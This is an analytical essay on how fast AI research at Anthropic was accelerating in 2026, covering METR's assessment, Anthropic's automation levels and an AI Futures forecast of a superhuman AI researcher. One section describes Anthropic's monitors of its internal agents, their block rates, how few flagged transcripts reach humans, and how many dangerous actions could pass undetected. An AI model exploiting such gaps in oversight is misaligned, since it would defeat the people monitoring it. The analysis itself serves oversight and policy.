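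The European law also allows for errors in the proxy. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company above it can argue that its model does not pose one. This flexibility is necessary because the amount of training needed for a given ability keeps falling. According to Anthropic's 2025 policy, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with 10²⁵ operations a little over two years later. If Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain from improvements after the main training run is included, the time falls to 13 months, although some of those improvements use computation that the laws also count.

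Training compute also doesn't measure most of what happens once a model is in use. The special adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 required no additional training. A company can let a model work longer on each problem, or run a million copies instead of a thousand, without bringing it closer to a legal threshold.

Training compute is least informative as a proxy for automated research, where the danger comes from how fast a company improves its methods. In Anthropic's 81-fold example, the pace of progress doubles while training compute triples as usual, so a regulator who looked only at compute would see nothing unusual. And once every leading model is above the compute threshold, it no longer distinguishes a company whose AI writes a little code from one whose AI runs most of the research.

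Regulators could ask for evidence about the research itself, but existing rules mostly apply to individual models. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap suggests that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. The company plans to publish a policy framework on that subject in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

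## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic: testing a speed threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, investigate the pace of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), together with a review of Anthropic's latest Risk Report.

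Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace, so that range extends from well below the threshold to far above it.

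### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline requests and redact any non-public information before publication. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

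METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. During talks with Anthropic, one member of the team received a job offer from the company, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, and the multiplier does not depend on it.

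### From benchmark scores to a multiplier

METR's published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's version probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks, according to a discussion on the blog of Benjamin Todd. To get a progress multiplier from the index, METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

multiplier = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

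The main estimate is that the later trend rises 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one. According to *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments (dprkay, 2026), the later trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one rose by about 15. METR dated models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access to them.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
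| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

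A simplified index shows how much an estimate of speed-up depends on benchmark difficulty. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is σ(*c* − *d*), where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's time-horizon formula. A model scores 50% when *c* equals *d*. If a company's models go in one year from 50% on an old benchmark to 50% on a harder one, their capability has risen by the difference in difficulty. If they gained 2 points the year before, the same test scores would mean that progress has sped up 1.5 times if the new benchmark is 3 points harder than the old one, or 2.5 times if it is 5 points harder.

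To estimate that difference, an analyst needs models with informative scores on both benchmarks, but few scores near the top of a benchmark are informative. In the simplified index, a model 3 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and one 4 points above it scores 98%, so a handful of faulty questions could hide a point of progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the research abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

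A speed threshold based on the slope of a benchmark index shares the weaknesses of task scores. AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, while Anthropic's policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. METR found earlier that agents improved at similar rates on tidy and messy tasks, which is some reason to think the acceleration extends beyond the tasks AECI covers, but the models it tested were released before the acceleration began.

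The 1.4 figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that including theirs distorts the comparison. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the lower figure among the assessment's important limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

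### A jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's Opus line, scored far above the previous trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it valid to argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but not once newer internal models are included. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7, reported in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9.

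A combination of a one-time jump and a steeper slope also remains possible. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. If Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year and gained 29 in the past year, a steady new slope of 29 would explain the gain, but so would a slope of 24.5 plus a single jump of 4.5. Only the slope of 29 implies that Anthropic will keep improving its models at nearly twice the old rate.

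### What sped Anthropic up

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Beyond that, METR relied on judgement. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, by October 2026.

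METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

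*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a long-running thread, offers a rival explanation in a November 2026 comment on METR's findings. It suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of increase also about doubled. They followed a roughly straight line before and after that change.

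Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, because agents were not good enough yet. If agents were the main cause at Anthropic, one might also expect OpenAI, which has good agents too, to have sped up a second time, but its public scores show only one change.

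A better training method should produce a steeper line that stays straight, as OpenAI's did, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. One year of models is too little data to tell the two explanations apart, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Both causes may have contributed to the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI has greatly increased the amount of research labour, but thinks some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. METR adds that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to its usual pace would look like an acceleration.

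### Twelve times faster at one's own work

Anthropic's employees also estimated their own speed by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. For October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model had sped up their work about 12-fold, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. An average can also differ greatly from a typical answer. For example, if nine people say 4 and one says 84, the average is 12. A commenter on wunan's forum page cited figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times but a mean of more than 3.

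The poll and the twofold progress multiplier are consistent. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated the speedup AI would have to give researchers to double the pace of progress.

1. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, training methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
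2. Finding better methods takes both labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If the two matter equally, research output is √(*L* × *C*). With *C* unchanged, doubling output requires 4 times the labour and tripling it requires 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, so Cotra puts the current labour uplift at perhaps 10.

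Cotra's 10 is close to the poll's 12, but the second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. To make methods improve 2.5 times as fast, labour uplift would have to be about 6 if labour and computing power had equal weight, under 4 if labour's weight were 0.7, and about 21 if it were 0.3. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't help settle whether it did.

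A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense is a very strong claim, because it means AI is as useful as giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied a similar definition to an earlier self-report of a fourfold gain and considered even that very unlikely.

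Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed, but they measure something narrower than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

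### What happened when METR timed developers

The 2025 trial that made METR doubt Anthropic's February survey was randomised, involved experienced open-source developers and ran from February to June. It compared tasks on which the developers could use AI tools with tasks on which they could not, and found that AI slowed them down by about 20%, contrary to their own impression. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's agents, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the developers' mistaken impression is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

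METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. The main reason was that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose AI makes five developers three times as fast and five others 1.1 times as fast. If the first five refuse to join, the trial measures a speedup of 1.1 times, although the average across all ten is about 2 times.

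Two other problems affected the data. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI improves, because the people who benefit most have the strongest reason to avoid the group without AI.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on which question is asked. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which people reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but a median increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR expected speed to overstate value, since an experiment that somebody runs only because AI made it easy is probably worth less, on average, than those they would have run anyway. Respondents put the gain in value at 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, at 1.3 times for March 2025.

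### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already assessed its own speed in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software and that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). Anthropic lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

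METR also saw the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

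In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic's best guess may still have been right. But no available method could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording made a close result look like a clear negative. A plausible crossing is important information for an early warning, even if the central estimate is slightly below the threshold.

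By November Anthropic had changed its language. Cotra quotes its stock-market filing as stating that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and concludes from METR's findings that it already has. The findings are less conclusive than that, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest one the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's estimate of about two is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 25% faster than in that period, the threshold would be 2.5 times METR's baseline, so an acceleration of 2 would fall short but one of 3 would be enough.

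### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

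METR saw material it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the published AECI trend and argue about its slope, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did, but they can't check why most of the team settled on two despite the lower estimates, or why it credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. They also can't test its finding that no bottleneck was holding back Anthropic's progress. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

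Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not end the disagreement, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. That is a good reason to show it to a second group of evaluators, who might weigh it differently. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena it.

Anthropic's defence is reasonable for details of how it trains its models, since rivals could copy them, which would speed up the whole industry. It is much weaker for summary figures. A central estimate of just under two would not help anyone train a better model, but the public learned of it only in November, from METR's review.

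## Anthropic's automation levels: how much human direction the work needs

METR could publish little of its evidence that AI had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Another way to study AI's role is to ask who makes the decisions in each piece of research. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its AI research Claude does and how the company monitors its AI agents and divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to update the figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

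### How Anthropic rates its own research

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 (IT Home), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model judged their automation levels.

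The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, alone or with AI assisting | Under 10% |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | People and AI together | Over 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of it from high-level instructions, and people supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI, with no human involvement | None |

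In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

The headline figures are shares of the work, which makes more sense than an average level because nobody knows whether the steps from AL3 to AL4 and from AL4 to AL5 are the same size. But a share depends on how much each kind of work counts. If all 378 of the finest categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them. Weighting by staff time could give a very different figure, since a category that takes up a tenth of the researchers' week would count ten times as much as one that takes up a hundredth.

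### One task moving up a level

Suppose the company that uses Heron, the invented system from earlier, is training a new model when the model's error rate jumps. At AL3, an engineer and Heron look for the cause together. The engineer suspects a batch of bad data, Heron tests the idea and reports back, and the engineer suggests another possible cause. They go through ten rounds of this.

At AL4, the engineer asks Heron to find the cause and propose a fix. Heron lists possible causes, decides which to test first and writes a single report, which the engineer reads before approving the fix. At AL5, Heron would notice the jump, repair the fault and restart the training with nobody involved.

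The one change from AL3 to AL4 is that Heron, instead of the engineer, chooses what to test next. Heron doesn't have to be any faster. If the engineer checks the report carefully, the job may not take less of their time, so labour uplift could stay the same while the automation level rises.

Many kinds of work can also move up a level at the same time. If a quarter of Anthropic's categories were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could account for the whole rise to 26%. This makes the index hard to extrapolate. Benchmarks have the same problem when many of their questions are about equally difficult.

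In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the curve. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line through the two readings reaches 90% in late November 2027, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches it around the end of January 2027. On either curve, Claude could lead 90% of the work without doing any of it at AL5.

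### Less direction and less checking are different things

An agent that needs little direction can still have every action checked. When an engineer pastes in a few lines of AI-written code without reading them, both the automation level and the amount of checking are low. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed separate metrics for how far AI research has been automated and whether oversight keeps pace.

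Anthropic's oversight figures show how much the two can differ. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary by Park (2026), reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once in August on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone. All agent actions passed through a monitor. One system examines actions before the agent carries them out, and that month it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human reviewer.

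Software therefore monitors everything, while human reviewers see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The automation levels don't measure either kind of monitoring. Anthropic could switch off both without changing any level, or let Claude lead twice as much work while still monitoring every action in the same way.

Full coverage doesn't show that the monitor catches what it should. One block per 47,000 decisions is about 21,000 blocks per billion decisions. If every block was justified and the monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions, about 2,400 got past it. If it catches only 10%, about 190,000 did. The published block rate is the same in both cases. Park says that to distinguish these cases, outsiders would need the monitor's detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent testers who try to get past it.

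### Human attention as the bottleneck

An AL4 rating assumes that a person is supervising, but Anthropic's employees have little time to supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that employees worked with interactively logged six hours for every hour staff worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

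Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%. In a 40-hour week that is just under nine hours, less than half of the 20 they would need to read all of the output. Staff have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) links this to safety research from the 1980s, which held that automation gives people different work, not just less of it.

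The agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people, about 80% of interactive session time according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the 80% as a share of session delays, but Hochstein's account of the study also says that agents wait longer than they work. If the 80% is a share of session time, an agent in a one-hour session works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. Doubling its speed would shorten the session to 54 minutes, while halving the wait would shorten it to 36.

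A company that wants more output from such agents therefore gains more by having them ask fewer questions than by making them faster, so it has a reason to move work from AL3 to AL4 whether or not the agents are ready. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Hiring has changed in the same direction, with managers now putting more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. This is consistent with AI taking over the execution of research while people keep directing it, but other changes at the company, which tripled in size within a year, could also have contributed.

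The six-to-one ratio leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them. Anthropic has such agents, but none of its work is at AL5, the level for fully automated work. An agent may run unattended all night on one part of a job while people still choose the job and review the result.

Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders see these figures. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. The study's evidence on output comes from comparing 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The study acknowledges that the timing of adoption was not random, which weakens the comparison because engineers whose work suited agents probably adopted them first.

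### Claude as judge of its own role

The index relies on Claude to investigate and rate the work. Written records contain the instructions a researcher gave an agent but not the hour of thinking that led to them, so a judge working from these records could easily give Claude too much credit.

Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the work and collaborates on 70%. If the judge mistakes one in ten of the collaborative tasks for AI-led ones, and one in twenty of the AI-led tasks for collaborative ones, the reported share is

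0.95 × 20% + 0.10 × 70% = 26%

The February share, which was under 1%, limits how large such an error could have been. If the judge was making the same one-in-ten mistake then, Claude must have collaborated on less than a tenth of the work. The rise is also far too big for a constant error of this size to explain. It is harder to rule out that the judge began rating similar work higher between the two readings. Anthropic could test for that by having one version of the judge rate both months' work.

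According to Park, outside verification would need a common method, and a third party or another company's model would need to check the judge. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessors have. A simple test would be to have researchers rate a few hundred of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then look at the disagreements.

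### What "leads" leaves to people

Claude "leads" research at AL4 if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction, even if it doesn't decide what the research is for. In the example, Heron led the search for the fault after the engineer had decided that the fault was worth finding.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Many of these users worked in other occupations, and the sessions ended months before the August reading, so they don't directly test the 26% figure. But they show that an agent can do most of the work in a session while the user still sets its direction. Under this division of work, research taste, AI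 2027's term for skill at choosing experiments, falls mostly to the human.

The 26% also doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research would continue if its staff left, which is the question in Cotra's removal test. Nor does it measure how well Claude performs. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) notes that the index describes AI's role without comparing its performance with that of human researchers.

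### A changing mix of work

AI changes which research a company does as well as who does it. For this reason, a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted tasks and AI leads 20 of them. AI then makes small experiments so easy to run that the company adds 30 as new tasks, all led by AI. AI's share rises from 20% to 38% (50 out of 130), although people still lead the same 80 tasks.

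The share can also be too low. Once AI handles a kind of work entirely, people may stop discussing it on Slack, and a sample based partly on Slack would include less of it. Newman's "self-polluting" milestones had the same fault. The lack of discussion could make AL5 work harder to find, although it should still appear in the agents' own logs.

Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, because shoppers change what they buy as prices change. They often track the price of a fixed basket of goods and revise the basket at intervals. Anthropic could likewise publish one figure for the July 2026 tasks, with their original weights, and another for its current work. A rise in the fixed-task figure would mean that Claude had taken over decisions in existing work, while a rise in only the current-work figure would mean that the company had changed what it does.

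### Autonomy for convenience

Even with a fixed list of tasks, the level could rise either because Heron became better at choosing which suspect to test or because the engineer became too busy to choose. Google DeepMind's separate autonomy scale allows for the second case, but Anthropic's index would record AL4 in both.

The quality of the work should distinguish them, since handing over decisions too early should lead to more mistakes. The employment study found that people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is reassuring, but people can only reverse faults they notice, and an engineer who has no time to read the code will miss many of them.

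A stronger check is to give AI the tasks and grade the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that the research group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards the group applies to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. If Anthropic graded a sample of its AL4 work this way, a low score on a task that Claude leads would suggest that people had handed that task over too soon.

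### Epoch AI's standard task list

Anthropic's index resembles an idea that Epoch AI's newsletter had published in June. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026) proposed a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, with a rating of how far AI has automated each one. The list is named after O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of roughly 1,000 occupations and the tasks each involves. Epoch AI published the post as opinion, not as its official position.

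Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) summarises the objection that forecasters extrapolate trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as effective compute and METR's time horizon, even though neither measure describes what AI researchers do all day. A task list could show that AI leads data preparation while people still choose every large experiment, a difference that a single time horizon would hide.

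Anthropic adopted Epoch's levels but based its task list on its own records. Another company could use the same levels and report a much higher share of automated work just by dividing its most automated work into more categories. A shared list with fixed weights would prevent this and let a regulator compare the two companies. But it would fit each company less well, since a firm that buys its training data doesn't do some of the jobs done at a firm that makes its own.

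Standard lists also miss some tasks. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. They found that a fuller list can change estimates of how exposed a job is to AI. If AI led 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks on an AI company's list, but the list left out 20 more that only people do, AI's true share would be just under 22%. Tasks that nobody writes down, such as persuading another team to give up some of its chips, are the most likely to be missing and among the hardest to automate.

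Interviews could fill some of these gaps, but only if companies let outsiders conduct them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Anthropic's index is also voluntary and covers only one company, which could stop publishing it or change the method.

### Levels of self-improvement

Automation levels measure who does the research, while other scales measure how deeply AI changes the process that improves it. Duan and colleagues define five levels of recursive self-improvement. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), these range from AI that executes improvements to AI that improves the improvement process.

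Work can rank higher on one scale than on the other. If Heron repaired a training run with nobody involved, it would be at AL5 for that task, but it would only be executing an improvement. If Heron and its engineers together redesigned how their company decides which research methods to keep, the work would be at AL3, but it would target the improvement process, which is the subject of the highest of the five levels.

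*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) classifies systems separately by which part of them improves and by who drives the improvement, then arranges existing research into seven milestones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) uses a similar grid, with four categories of improvement on one axis and how far the system completes the improvement cycle by itself on the other. It uses the grid because researchers apply the term "self-improvement" to very different things, from a model revising its own answer to an agent rewriting its own code.

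*Compile Once, Run Cheap* shows that even a modest system can count as self-improving. Its agents build up reusable skills for robots while the underlying model stays unchanged. The paper places this process at the first three of the five levels and does not claim the fifth. It calls a gain self-improvement only when the gain is measured against a control version.

Anthropic's index has no such control. If Claude led 26% of the research, it could have made the next model much better, or added little because people would have found the same improvements anyway. The investor Ben Horowitz sets a stricter test, quoted by EconoTimes, with four conditions. Models must create more capable successors, each successor must need less computing power and train faster, and the gains must continue in later generations. Horowitz said in October that "zero of those four" had been met. Even an index reading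 of 100% at AL5 would not show whether they had, because a fully automated research team can still run into diminishing returns.

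## The November 2026 AI Futures forecast: one stage dated by several measures

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. The forecast combined METR's findings with Anthropic's automation levels and Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

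Lifland and colleagues call an AI a SAR if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), explains that such a system must do all the coding for a leading AI project. It must also match a top human team at choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. *AI 2027* dated its SAR to August 2027 but required it to work at 30 times human speed, so the old and new dates refer to slightly different events.

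The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters are calling for such a slowdown, so if the dates pass without a SAR, it may be because companies deliberately slowed down.

### How a doubled pace becomes 1.7

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's contribution as a progress multiplier of 1.7. Two ways of interpreting the 80% both give a multiplier of about 1.7.

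If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. The other reading treats the causes as factors that multiply together, and gives AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 × 2^0.2 = 1.74 × 1.15 = 2

Here AI contributes a factor of 1.74, and everything else contributes a factor of 1.15. The result depends heavily on the inputs and hardly at all on which of the two readings is used. The table uses the logarithmic reading.

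| Pace compared with the earlier trend | AI's multiplier if its share is 80% | AI's multiplier if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers included) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's conclusion) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Even if the 80% were exact, the values that would not have surprised METR allow anything from 1.2 to 2.4.

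### Why this is not a 1.7-fold labour uplift

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all of AI progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. This is because, as in Cotra's tenfold estimate, extra labour loses some of its effect at each step towards better models. For example, methods might account for only half of progress, as AI 2027 assumed, and labour might matter only as much as computing power for experiments in finding them.

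| Quantity | Starting from a labour uplift of 1.7 | Starting from a progress multiplier of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Speed-up in methods | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Speed-up in AI progress overall | 1.15 | 1.7 |

In the middle column, methods improve √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast, and averaging that with unchanged growth in training compute gives 1.15. The right-hand column starts from an average of 1.7, which requires methods to improve 2.4 times as fast and therefore takes 2.4², or about 5.8, times the labour. Cotra's allowance for diminishing returns would raise that last figure.

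### Five months ahead of the scenario

To compare the estimate with AI 2027, the team used its current model to roughly reproduce the scenario. According to 凤凰网, the reproduction reaches an overall multiplier of 1.7 around April 2027, five months after the date of METR's estimate.

The size of this lead depends on how one accounts for the delay between a discovery and its use, since a new method improves a model only after it goes into a training run. Without that delay, the lead would be about half as long. AI 2027's multiplier for software alone is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 5 when the superhuman coder arrives in March, so it would pass the 2.4 in the table above some time in January.

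### Six methods and their dates

The team then dated the SAR in several ways.

| Method | Main assumption | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' reports of their own speed keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research at each level keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
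| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more help than the last, and this increase continues in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an accelerating cycle | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | The model is right in those simulated futures where AI's multiplier is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

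The research-taste method assumes the least acceleration but still gives an early date. Suppose AI needs a hypothetical 25 more points on Anthropic's index to match the best human researchers. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, that would take 20 months, until July 2028. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, it would take just over ten months, until September 2027. The faster pace brings the date forward by almost ten months, even without any further acceleration. The team's own calculation gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

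The labour-uplift method gives the latest date and uses the softest evidence. Lifland and colleagues point out that employees may exaggerate, but also that an exponential curve may be too slow. The August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* shows how much depends on the starting figure. It used a similar method to date the automated coder. The quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If uplift is *u* now, must reach *U*, and uplift minus one doubles every *D* months, the wait is

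D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

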